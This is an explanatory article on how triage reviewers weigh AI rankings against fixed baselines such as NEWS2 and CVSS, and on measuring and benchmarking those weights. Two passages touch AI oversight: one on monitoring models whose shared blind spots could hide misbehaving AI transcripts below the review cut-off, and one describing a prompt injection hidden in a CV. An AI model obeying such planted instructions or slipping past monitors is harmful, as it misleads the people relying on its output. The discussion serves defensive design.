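# How human reviewers weight AI rankings shown alongside deterministic baselines

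## The reviewer, the AI ranking and the baseline

Triage is the work of deciding which cases to deal with first when there are more cases than people can deal with at once. The word is best known from medicine, but security teams also triage alerts and software flaws, auditors triage flagged records, and planners triage the forecasts that look doubtful. Someone doing this work may now have two priorities for each case on one screen, one from an AI system and one from a simple rule. An invented screen for four patients on a hospital ward could look like this:

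| Bed | AI priority (1 = see first) | NEWS2 score (higher = more urgent) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The *reviewer* is the person who decides a case's final priority, here perhaps the nurse in charge. The *AI ranking*, in the middle column, is an ordering or priority score from a learned model, which may be a language model. The model could draw on laboratory results and free-text notes as well as vital signs. The *baseline*, on the right, is an ordering or score from a fixed rule or formula that always gives the same result for the same inputs.

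Both columns rank bed 4 first. Bed 11 is harder to judge because it is second in the AI ranking and last in the baseline, which makes it a *discordant case*, one that the two rank far apart. The nurse has to choose between bed 11 and bed 7 for the next visit. Either choice gives each column a weight, possibly zero, and that weight may have little to do with how much the column should count.

### Baselines from medicine, security and forecasting

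The scores on the ward's screen follow the second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which NHS England recommends for spotting adult patients whose condition is getting worse. Under the method in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff score six routine readings (respiration rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature) from 0 to 3 according to how far each is from normal. They then add up the points, with 2 more if the patient needs supplemental oxygen.

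The patient in Bed 7 could score 6 on the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), by taking 22 breaths a minute (2 points), having an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), and being alert and breathing room air (0). A patient who scores 5 or 6 needs an urgent review by a clinician, and one who scores 7 or more needs an emergency assessment.

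In security, the usual baseline is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US-based non-profit FIRST maintains. An analyst describes a software flaw by choosing values for a set of metrics: whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a user's help, how badly it would expose confidential data, and so on. In version 3.1 there are eight of these for the basic score. A formula then turns the choices into a number from 0 to 10, and anything from 9.0 up counts as critical. (Version 4.0 has been out since 2023, but the research below concerns 3.1.)

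The AI ranking beside a CVSS score might come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which presented the model's third version, reported that using it to patch critical flaws took one-eighth the effort of a comparable CVSS strategy. Because the paper compared one patching strategy with another, this result does not show how a person uses the two scores together.

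Forecasters have an even simpler baseline, last year's value for the same month. If a shop sold 400 heaters in December 2025, the baseline forecast for December 2026 is 400. A planner with thousands of products can prioritize them by how far this forecast exceeds the stock on hand, then compare that ranking with one based on an AI model's forecasts.

### What "deterministic" means

All three baselines are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output, but that output can still be wrong. If the shop sold its 400 heaters only because a competitor closed that month, the seasonal baseline will predict the same sales a year later, every time someone runs it. NEWS2 may be unreliable in patients with spinal cord injury, because the injury disturbs pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using the score in children under 16 or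 in pregnancy, and calls it an aid and "not a substitute for competent clinical judgement".

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* describes a case in CVSS version 3.0 where raising one input from Low to High, which should never lower the score, reduced it from 5.6 to 5.5. Any calculator that followed the specification would have repeated the error. Two calculators could also give different scores for identical inputs, because programming languages and hardware handle decimal fractions slightly differently. Version 3.1 redefined the rounding step to prevent this, and one combination of inputs that scores 4.7 under version 3.0 scores 4.6 under 3.1. Whoever sets up a review should therefore record the baseline's version along with the score.

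A larger weakness is that a person sometimes chooses the inputs. FIRST gives the example of a flaw that lets a remote attacker read the administrator's password off a web server. The analyst knows that the password leaks but not whether the attacker can log in anywhere with it, so the analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the score is 7.5 ("high"). An analyst who assumed that the attacker could log in would also rate the damage to integrity and availability as high, and the same formula would return 9.8 ("critical").

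CVSS scores vary between analysts, and also when the same analyst scores a flaw again. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users score common types of flaw and found inconsistent choices on several metrics. Nine months later, 59 of them volunteered to score the same flaws again, and 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their earlier ones, although the formula had not changed. Of those surveyed, 85% found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. A reviewer who treats a CVSS score as an objective check on an AI ranking is therefore partly comparing the ranking with another analyst's judgment.

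NEWS2 depends much less on human choices, but it still depends on some. New confusion adds 3 points to a patient's score, and the Royal College of Physicians warns that the signs may be subtle. If a nurse decides that the patient in bed 7 is newly confused, the score rises from 6 to 9.

Determinism does not cleanly separate the baseline from the AI ranking, because a trained model with frozen weights can also return the same score for the same inputs. But developers retrain such models, and a language model may give different answers on repeated runs. By contrast, anyone with the chart can work out bed 7's baseline score by hand and see where each point came from.

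### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of what psychologists know about how people weigh someone else's estimate against their own comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. It lets researchers study how a person uses advice separately from the rest of a group discussion.

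A participant, the judge, gets a question with a numerical answer, such as the distance between two cities, and gives a first estimate, say 300 km. The judge then sees an estimate of 400 km made independently by another person, the advisor, and gives a final estimate, say 330 km. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the judge closes. Here the judge has moved 30 of the 100 km, so the weight is 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. The researcher can also compare the final estimate with the true distance and with the result of a standard rule, such as averaging the two estimates (350 km).

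On the ward's screen, the reviewer is the judge, and the AI ranking and the baseline are both advisors. The final estimate is the priority the reviewer acts on. The first estimate would be the priority the reviewer gives a patient after reading the case and before looking at either column, but the ward has no equivalent because both columns are visible as soon as the screen opens. If the nurse visits bed 11 second, nobody can tell afterwards whether the nurse independently agreed with the AI ranking or followed it. The true answer is also harder to find. A researcher can look up the distance between two cities, but a patient who recovers after an early visit may or may not have needed the visit.

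The laboratory findings also need to be applied with care because the typical experiment differs from work on a ward. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies, about four in five of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the participants are students or members of the public, the advice comes from anonymous peers, and the whole decision takes minutes. The review also left out applied research on medical, legal and financial advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review based on 120 articles, extended the same framework to AI advisors, which are closer to what is used on the ward. Neither review's literature closely matches the case of a nurse ordering a queue from two columns of priorities, so most of the evidence for that arrangement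 is by analogy.

### Names for the ways of getting the weight wrong

*Egocentric discounting* means giving one's own first estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can happen with any advisor, human or machine.

*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Baines and colleagues deliberately did not sort people's responses to AI into these two categories. Their choice is reasonable, because the same person may welcome an algorithm for one task and reject it for another.

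*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to one's own information, and *automation neglect* is giving it less. Unlike aversion and appreciation, strictly speaking, these terms require a standard for how much weight the output deserves. For example, a nurse who prefers the AI ranking to a colleague's opinion shows appreciation, and is right to prefer it if the ranking is better.

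*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's estimate to shift toward a number or position they have already seen. This can happen even if the person doesn't consider the number informative, so a nurse who glances at the AI column and decides to ignore it may still produce a ranking closer to the AI's.

### Two senses of independent judgment

Organizations often pair a human reviewer with an AI system to get an independent judgment. "Independent" can mean that the reviewer formed the judgment before seeing the AI's, or that the reviewer makes mistakes on different cases from the AI. A reviewer who judges first can still make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

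Suppose that 100 urgent patients come through the ward in a year. Working from the admission notes alone, the nurse would rank 10 of them too low, and the AI ranking also places 10 too low. The nurse always writes down an order before seeing the AI ranking, so the AI ranking doesn't influence that order. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the AI ranking will also misplace about one of the nurse's ten. But suppose the AI model draws on the same admission notes, and the notes describe each of those ten patients as "anxious" when the patient in fact has a blood clot in the lung. Then both rank all ten too low. Worse, the nurse sees that the two rankings match and feels surer than before.

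A nurse who sees the AI ranking before examining the patient may still catch things that no note contains, and so make different errors from the AI. Timing matters because seeing the AI's answer can draw the reviewer's errors towards it, but it is the difference in errors that protects patients. From here on, *independent judgment* means a judgment that the reviewer forms from the case itself and whose errors do not simply repeat the AI's.

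### Where triage departs from the laboratory task

Triage differs from estimating the distance between two cities in three ways. The reviewer has two sources of advice, the AI ranking and the baseline. The advice is a ranking of cases rather than a quantity, and that ranking determines which cases get attention at all.

Some laboratory studies do show the judge several opinions, typically from similar peers. A learned model and a fixed formula work very differently, but they may use the same data. If the ward's AI model takes in the vital signs that make up NEWS2, or the NEWS2 score itself, the two columns will agree partly because they share inputs. A reviewer who counts that agreement as two separate pieces of evidence commits what researchers call *signal dependence neglect*. Disagreement is just as easy to misread, because the columns may measure different things. CVSS measures how severe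 a flaw is, and FIRST warns against using it alone to assess risk, while the exploit-prediction model estimates how likely an attack is. A severe flaw that nobody is likely to exploit should score high on CVSS and low on the exploit-prediction model, even when both are correct.

A ranking also differs from a numerical estimate. A judge can change an estimate from 300 km to 330 km without changing any other answer, but a nurse who moves bed 11 up one place moves another bed down. Ranks also don't show how far apart patients are, so the first and second may be nearly tied, or the first may be in far greater danger. NEWS2 totals are whole numbers from 0 to 20, so several patients on a full ward will often share a score, whereas a strict ranking has no ties. Some changes in rank also matter more than others, since moving from eleventh to tenth matters a great deal if the staff can see ten patients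 and very little if they can see thirty.

Triage differs most from the laboratory at that cut-off, because a laboratory judge answers every question. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the public catalogue of software flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries that year, or more than 300 a day. Security alerts pile up too. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst ever makes a decision. Those alerts get no first or final estimate, and often their outcome is not recorded, so a bad ranking near the bottom of the list can go unnoticed for a long time. A quick look below the cut-off would seldom help. In one large operation that their survey cites, only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was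 linked to a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing a prioritization method by scoring only as much of the list as the analysts can get through in a day, and comparing the result with a baseline that sorts by severity alone.

The cut-off also makes it harder to distinguish AI that advises from AI that acts. Baines and colleagues reviewed only AI that advises and leaves the decision to a person, and excluded systems that act unless somebody overrides them. A queue that opens in the AI's order is close to the excluded kind, because a reviewer who starts at the top and works down until the shift ends has adopted the AI ranking in full, perhaps without deciding to.

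Flagged AI outputs form one such queue. A monitoring model scores each transcript from a chatbot or software agent for signs of misbehavior, a fixed rule counts simple events such as attempts to open off-limits files, and a reviewer reads as many transcripts as the day allows. If the monitoring model and the model under review had similar training, they may share blind spots. The AI ranking could then put the transcripts that most need a human reader below the cut-off, and a high count in the baseline column may be the reviewer's best chance of finding them.

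## Measuring how much weight each ranking gets

To measure how much weight the nurse gives each column, the ward needs the nurse's first estimate, which its current screen doesn't collect. Suppose the ward changes its procedure so that the nurse examines each patient and enters an urgency score from 0 to 100, then sees the AI ranking and the baseline on the same scale and enters a final score. The ward then has four numbers per patient.

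With one source of advice, the usual formula is

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A nurse who first scores a patient at 40, sees an AI score of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two scores, so the AI's weight is 0.5.

But the baseline is on the screen too, and for this patient it is 50. The same formula gives the baseline a weight of (60 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 2, as if the nurse had gone twice as far as the baseline suggested. The trouble is that each calculation credits one column with the whole move of 20 points. A two-source equation shares the move out:

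final = w0 × first + wA × AI + wB × baseline

The three weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, and w0 is the weight the nurse keeps on the first score. For this patient the equation reduces to 20 = 40wA + 10wB. If the nurse ignored the baseline, wA is 0.5. If the nurse dropped the first score, wA is 0.33 and wB is 0.67. Every AI weight between 0.33 and 0.5 also fits, so we cannot determine the AI weight from this patient alone.

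A second patient can show how much weight each score gets. Suppose the nurse's first score is 60, the AI score is 30, the baseline is 70, and the final score is 52. The only weights that fit both patients are 0.4 for the AI, 0.4 for the baseline, and 0.2 for the nurse's first score. If the nurse's final score had been 45 instead, the weights would have been 0.5 for the AI and 0 for the baseline.

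Real reviewers aren't this consistent, so no set of weights will fit every case exactly. The standard remedy is to choose the weights that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual judgments. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) did this with the final forecasts from all participants and rounds of an online forecasting game with two AI advisors.

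### Why discordant cases carry the information

If the AI score and the baseline had both been 80 for the first patient, the equation would have been 20 = 40wA + 40wB. We could then work out that the two weights add up to 0.5, but not how to divide that total between them. More patients with matching scores wouldn't help, so the information about the split comes from discordant cases, where the two scores differ.

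Liu and Sinchaisri point out that the gaps between the first estimate and the two pieces of advice must also not be collinear, which here means that one gap must not be a fixed multiple of the other. If the baseline were always a quarter as far from the nurse's first score as the AI, the columns would disagree about every patient, but every patient would still yield the same equation. The ward needs some patients for whom only the AI's score is far from the nurse's first score, and some for whom only the baseline's is. When the two columns share inputs, a month's log may contain few of either.

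The fit also gives more influence to cases with large gaps, in proportion to the square of the gap. A patient whose AI score is 40 points from the nurse's first score counts 16 times as much as one whose AI score is 10 points away. This can change the result a lot. In the rounds with a single advisor, Liu and Sinchaisri got a weight of 0.65 for one of their AI advisors when they pooled all the rounds, but 0.38 when they averaged the simple formula within each participant and then across participants. Pooling gave that AI more weight than a human expert (0.65 against 0.55) and averaging gave it less (0.38 against 0.44), although the data were too noisy to establish either difference.

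Both figures are valid. The pooled weight mostly describes what people did when their answers were far from the advisor's, while the average describes a typical person on a typical question. The pooled weight seems more relevant to triage, since large gaps move patients up and down the queue. A ward that reports only one figure should say which it is.

The weight itself may also differ between small and large gaps. In Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, participants received computer-generated advice that differed from their own first estimates by 5% to 75%. The weight they gave it was low for the nearest advice, rose steeply as the distance grew, and then slowly declined. A weight measured on one mix of cases may therefore not hold for another, so it is safer to calculate it separately for small,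 medium and large gaps.

### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose a nurse keeps their own first score for six patients and adopts the AI score for the other four. The average weight of advice is 0.4, although the nurse never moved 40% of the way toward the AI score for any patient. A manager who saw only the average might conclude that the nurse was blending the two scores.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalyzed three sets of advice-taking data and found the same shape in each. The weights piled up at 0 and at 1, with a third peak in between. They describe this with a *dual-hurdle model*, which splits a response to advice into two stages. First the person declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1) or compromises, each with some probability. Only a person who compromises reaches the second stage, which is choosing how far to move. The model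 represents that choice with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

A nurse who keeps their own ranking half the time, adopts the AI's 30% of the time and moves halfway toward it the other 20% gives the AI an average weight of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as a nurse who always moves 40% of the way.

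In the full model, each probability and the size of the compromise can depend on features of the case, such as the size of the gap or whether the advice came from an algorithm, so an analyst can see which stage a feature affects. When Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to a well-known 2019 study of algorithm appreciation, they found that people gave algorithmic advice more weight because they were more likely to adopt it outright in the first stage. Those who compromised did not move noticeably further toward the advice when it came from an algorithm. If a new label on the ward's AI column raised the average weight from 0.3 to 0.4, an analyst would want to know whether all the nurses were taking a little more notice of the column or a few had started copying it.

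A simpler version of the same analysis reports how often people didn't change their answer at all, and then the average over the cases where they did. In *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017) had 191 students estimate 100 distances between capital cities. Students who saw themselves as more independent and capable gave advice less weight. That relationship disappeared once the researchers left out the trials where a student hadn't changed their estimate. These students ignored advice more often, but when they did change an estimate, they moved it about as far as everyone else did.

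*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis presented at a conference, applied the dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted advice in full relatively rarely. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

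This makes the nurse who never compromises look unusual by laboratory standards, but the proportions may differ on a ward. A laboratory participant has to type a final number for every question and can type a compromise as easily as any other number, whereas a nurse who works down a list in the AI's order adopts the ranking without taking any extra step. Outright adoption could well be more common on a ward, and staff can check by counting the three responses in the ward's own log.

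The weight given to each ranking is also worth measuring separately for each reviewer. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß concluded from existing experiments that individual differences in advice taking can be measured with high reliability, as people who give advice more weight on some questions also tend to do so on others. They found no such reliability for anchoring. With enough cases per nurse, a ward may therefore be able to learn which of its nurses rely on advice, but it should be cautious about labelling anyone as prone to anchoring.

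### Yes/no decisions

Many triage decisions have only two answers. A nurse calls a doctor now or doesn't, and a security analyst escalates an alert or closes it. A reviewer can't move 40% of the way from "no" to "yes", so researchers instead count how often reviewers switch answers.

A reviewer can switch to the AI's answer only when their first decision differs from it, and in a yes/no decision one of the two must then be right. The two rates to measure are therefore how often the reviewer switches when the AI is right and how often they switch when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, use the term *relative AI reliance* for the first rate. Its counterpart, *relative self-reliance*, is how often the reviewer keeps a right first decision when the AI is wrong, so it equals 1 minus the second rate.

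Take two invented nurses who each disagree at first with the AI about 40 patients. The AI is right about 30 of them.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 30) | 18 | 24 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | 6 | 0 |
| All switches (of 40) | 24 | 24 |
| Right final decisions (of 40) | 22 | 34 |

Both nurses switch 24 times, so their overall share of switches is the same. But nurse A switches to 60% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, as would happen if the nurse couldn't tell right advice from wrong. Nurse B switches to 80% of the right advice and none of the wrong. Of the 22 experiments, eight reported the overall share of switches and eight reported the share of decisions that agreed with the AI, but neither figure would distinguish these nurses.

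An older measure, still common, counts a final decision as *over-reliance* whenever it matches wrong AI advice, even if the reviewer had already made the same mistake before seeing that advice. A nurse who never looks at the AI column can therefore appear to rely on it too much. The two switching rates avoid this problem, but they require someone to establish the right answer for each case. Outcomes in triage are often ambiguous, which is one reason to insert seeded errors.

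With two columns, the ward can sort the cases by whether only the AI, only the baseline, or both contradicted the nurse's first decision. If the nurse switches in half of the cases where only the AI disagreed and a tenth of those where only the baseline did, the AI column has much more influence.

Confidence ratings can reveal some of the smaller effects that yes/no answers miss. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes/no prediction, saw AI advice and decided again, rating their confidence from 1 to 7 both times. For example, if a reviewer sticks with "not urgent" but their confidence drops from 6 to 3, they have responded to the AI in a way that counting only changed answers would miss.

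Confidence is worth recording alongside numerical scores, because advice can raise it even when the measured weight of that advice is close to zero. In the first experiment on distance by Schultze and colleagues, participants ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time, yet near advice made them more confident in their answers. On a ward, the extra confidence might lead a nurse to skip a second look at the patient.

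### What changes with ranks

The experiments so far used numbers or yes/no answers, so their measures need some adapting for ordered lists. If a hospital ranks 300 patients and its staff can see ten today, a patient who moves from 2nd to 12th misses a visit today, while a move from 202nd to 212th changes almost nothing. A fit on raw ranks would count both moves the same.

One remedy is to convert ranks to scores that put more distance between positions near the top of the list. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 2nd and 12th is about 37 times the gap between 202nd and 212th. If the nurse first ranks a patient 2nd, the AI ranks the same patient 12th, and the nurse settles on 7th, the weight of advice is 0.5 when calculated from the ranks and 0.7 when calculated from their logarithms. Because the scale changes the weight, an analyst should choose it before looking at the results.

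The logarithm is only a convention, and a hospital with good records could instead replace each AI rank and each NEWS2 score with the share of past patients at that level who needed emergency care. This would also solve a problem of scale. The two-source equation assumes that the reviewer's, the AI's and the baseline's scores are all on the same scale, and their weights can't be compared otherwise.

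Another problem with ranks is that moving one patient moves others. In the example of the four beds on the ward's screen, the AI's order is 4, 11, 7, 2 and the baseline's is 4, 7, 2, 11. Suppose the nurse's first order matches the baseline and the final order is 4, 7, 11, 2. The nurse moved only bed 11, placing it ahead of bed 2. But this dropped bed 2 from 3rd to 4th, where the AI ranked it, so the formula gives the AI a weight of 1 for bed 2 even though the nurse may not have reconsidered that patient.

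Comparing pairs avoids this. Four beds make six pairs, and the AI and the baseline order two of them differently: bed 11 against bed 7, and bed 11 against bed 2. The nurse first ordered both pairs as the baseline does, then switched to the AI's order on one. Over many queues, the share of such switches shows how far the AI ranking moves reviewers away from an order that matches the baseline. Pairs with tied NEWS2 scores don't count, because the baseline doesn't order them.

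Long queues produce very many pairs, most of them far below the cut-off. The analyst can keep only the pairs in which the AI ranking puts one patient above the cut-off and the other below it, or can record only whether each patient made today's list and use the switching rates. Pairs from one queue overlap (bed 11 is in both of the pairs above), so they aren't independent evidence. To judge how certain a result is, the analyst should resample whole reviewers or whole queues. Liu and Sinchaisri did the equivalent for their forecasting game by refitting the weights to 20,000 random resamples of their participants.

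### Tiny gaps and truncated values

The simple formula divides by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, so it can give extreme weights when that gap is small. If the nurse's first score is 40 and the AI score is 41, a final score of 43 gives a weight of 3 and a final score of 38 gives −2. If the first score and the AI score are identical, the weight can't be calculated. Schultze and colleagues lost 6.6% of the trials in their first study on personality this way. According to *Ratios* (2007), a general statistical paper, the most common methods of calculating confidence limits for a ratio can also make them much too narrow.

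Many researchers drop cases with small gaps. Liu and Sinchaisri excluded gaps under five units, and found that thresholds from just above zero to ten gave nearly the same averages. Small gaps could matter more on a ward where the nurse and the AI usually agree. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates the weights directly. The regression doesn't divide by the gap, and it can give each reviewer a separate weight while still using everyone's data.

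Researchers also commonly truncate the weights, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. With one advisor this does little harm. In the same personality study, the weight was above 1 in only 0.6% of trials and below 0 in 1.6%.

Truncation can be seriously misleading when there are two columns. For the first patient in this section, the simple formula gave the baseline a weight of 2. Truncation would reduce that to 1, as if the nurse had adopted the baseline outright. Another patient might have a first score of 50, an AI score of 60, a baseline of 20 and a final score of 40. The AI's simple weight is then −1, which truncation turns into 0, as if the nurse had ignored the AI. Yet weights of 0.2 for the AI and 0.4 for the baseline fit this case exactly. The nurse may have used both columns and moved towards the baseline, which was further from the first score.

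The two-source fit has a milder form of the same weakness because it doesn't allow negative weights. A reviewer who distrusts the AI so much that a high AI score lowers their final score will appear to ignore the AI. Rerunning the fit without that restriction is an easy way to check for this.

### When there is no first judgment

If a workplace doesn't record reviewers' initial judgments, its log of final decisions can show how closely reviewers agree with each ranking, but not how much either ranking influenced them.

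Some statistical methods can estimate influence without a first judgment. In *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hütter used regression to do this for chains in which each person revises the previous person's answer. On a ward, though, a regression of nurses' final scores on AI scores would confuse the AI's influence with the effect of anything about the patient that shaped both scores, such as chest pain.

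Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing reviewers who see the AI ranking with similar reviewers who don't, on the same cases and preferably with random assignment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments of this kind, which don't require participants to give a first answer. In one, people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment and more confident than people without it, but their proportion of correct answers was about 18 percentage points lower.

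Such a comparison can also produce a rough weight. If unaided nurses give a patient an average score of 45, and nurses who see an AI score of 80 give an average of 59, the second average is 14 of the 35 points closer to the AI score, a weight of 0.4. Because this weight is an average over different people, it can't show whether any one nurse compromised, adopted the AI score or ignored it. If the baseline is on the screen anyway, the comparison group should see the baseline alone, to isolate the AI's influence.

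An unaided group is useful even when reviewers record a first judgment, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. Liu and Sinchaisri caution that the change from first to final forecast in their game doesn't measure the effect of the advice, since they had no group without advice. If nurses who see neither column also move bed 11 up when they score each patient a second time, the same move by nurses who saw the AI ranking shouldn't be attributed to it.

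## Working out how much weight each ranking deserves

In one of the examples above, a nurse gave the AI score a weight of 0.4, the baseline 0.4 and their own first score 0.2. The usual way to judge whether these weights are too high or too low is to compare them with the weights that would make the final scores as accurate as possible. Those best weights depend on how large each source's errors are and whether the sources tend to be wrong together. This method comes mainly from forecasting, so using it on a ward is an analogy, and the numbers have to come from the ward itself.

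The benchmark also requires all three scores to estimate the same thing, so it wouldn't work for a CVSS score and an exploit prediction.

### When the errors are independent

Suppose the nurse's first scores have an error standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 10 points, the AI's scores 8 and the baseline's 12. None of them is too high or too low on average, and their errors are unrelated. Squaring the standard deviations gives error variances of 100, 64 and 144. The error variance of the weighted score is then

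w0² × 100 + wA² × 64 + wB² × 144

where the weights sum to 1. Raising one weight slightly increases this total at a rate proportional to that weight times that source's variance. If the rate were higher for one source than for another, moving a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the error. At the best weights, the rates must therefore be equal:

100w0 = 64wA = 144wB

Each source deserves weight in proportion to the reciprocal of its error variance. The three reciprocals are 0.0100, 0.0156 and 0.0069, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.31 for the nurse, 0.48 for the AI and 0.21 for the baseline. The final scores have an error standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 8 for the AI alone.

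### When the AI and the baseline share inputs

If the AI model takes in the vital signs behind NEWS2, a misleading pulse reading can throw off both columns. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.6, while the nurse's errors remain unrelated to either. The covariance, which measures how far two errors move together, is the correlation times the two standard deviations: 0.6 × 8 × 12 = 57.6. The error variance of the weighted score gains a term, 2 × wA × wB × 57.6, and the condition for the best weights becomes

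100w0 = 64wA + 57.6wB = 57.6wA + 144wB

The second equality simplifies to 6.4wA = 86.4wB, so the AI deserves 13.5 times the baseline's weight. Putting that back into the first equality gives the nurse 9.2 times the baseline's weight. The three weights must sum to 1, so they are 0.39 for the nurse, 0.57 for the AI and 0.04 for the baseline.

The baseline gets almost no weight because it can no longer do much to correct the AI. Dividing the covariance by the AI's error variance gives 57.6 / 64 = 0.9, so when the AI score is 10 points too high, the baseline is on average 9 points too high. Including the baseline therefore offsets little of the AI's error, and the baseline adds errors of its own. Leaving it out would raise the standard deviation of the final error only from 6.23 to 6.25.

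A nurse who commits signal dependence neglect would keep using the weights for independent errors. The nurse who gave the baseline a weight of 0.4 is further off, because that is about ten times the correct weight.

If the correlation were above 0.67, the baseline's best weight would be negative. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that highly correlated forecasts tend to produce negative weights, and that ruling out negative weights has much the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances. On a ward, there is a simpler reason to rule them out: few clinicians would accept a formula that lowers a patient's priority because their NEWS2 score is high.

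### The case for keeping the baseline

The baseline column may be worth keeping despite its weight of 0.04. That weight describes the average case under present conditions, and the baseline may be most useful when something has gone wrong with the AI.

Free text is one way for that to happen. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite patient descriptions in a different tone or with different gender wording, then compared triage advice from ten physicians and five language models, including GPT-4o itself. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of decisions and the physicians in 90.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's language became more emotional or colloquial. Some rewrites might have changed the medical content, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians'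 majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, average accuracy across all the rewrites fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen2.5-32B, while the physicians' accuracy did not fall. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. On NEWS2, by contrast, a respiration rate of 22 scores 2 points regardless of how the patient talks.

In security, the text a language model reads may come from an attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading, and David C argues that this may never be fully fixable. A rule that counts attempts to open off-limits files isn't vulnerable to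 hidden instructions, provided the attacker can't tamper with the log.

The AI model may also change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 language-model services for more than four months. At six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. Their test detects very small changes, many of which may not affect a ranking. Still, a ward that measured its AI's errors in January can't assume the same model is running in June.

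A fixed formula doesn't change, but the conditions it describes can. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score for hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score with its original coefficients for each year from 2016 to 2020. Among patients in the top tenth of risk, the share who were hospitalized or died within that time fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Among all patients, the share fell by about the same proportion, from 3.8% to 3.0%, so much of the change was in what a high score meant rather than in who got one. The baseline therefore needs checking too, although staff know that its rule has stayed the same.

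An AI score isn't always more accurate than a deterministic one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays in seven hospitals. Its main measure was the chance that a score ranks a patient who soon dies or moves to intensive care above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. NEWS2, which doesn't use AI, reached 0.831. Of the three AI scores, the Epic Deterioration Index reached 0.808, the Rothman Index 0.828 and eCART 0.895. One of the paper's listed affiliations is AgileMD, which sells eCART, so a hospital should want to see the eCART result on its own patients. These figures measure ranking accuracy rather than error variance, so they don't convert directly into weights.

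A second AI model would be a poorer safeguard than a fixed rule. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six language models assigned urgency levels from nurse–patient conversations and agreed with one another more than with the correct levels. A ward can also use the baseline as a safeguard without averaging it into every score, for instance by giving every patient with a NEWS2 score of 7 or more an emergency assessment, regardless of their AI ranking.

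### Different weights for different types of case

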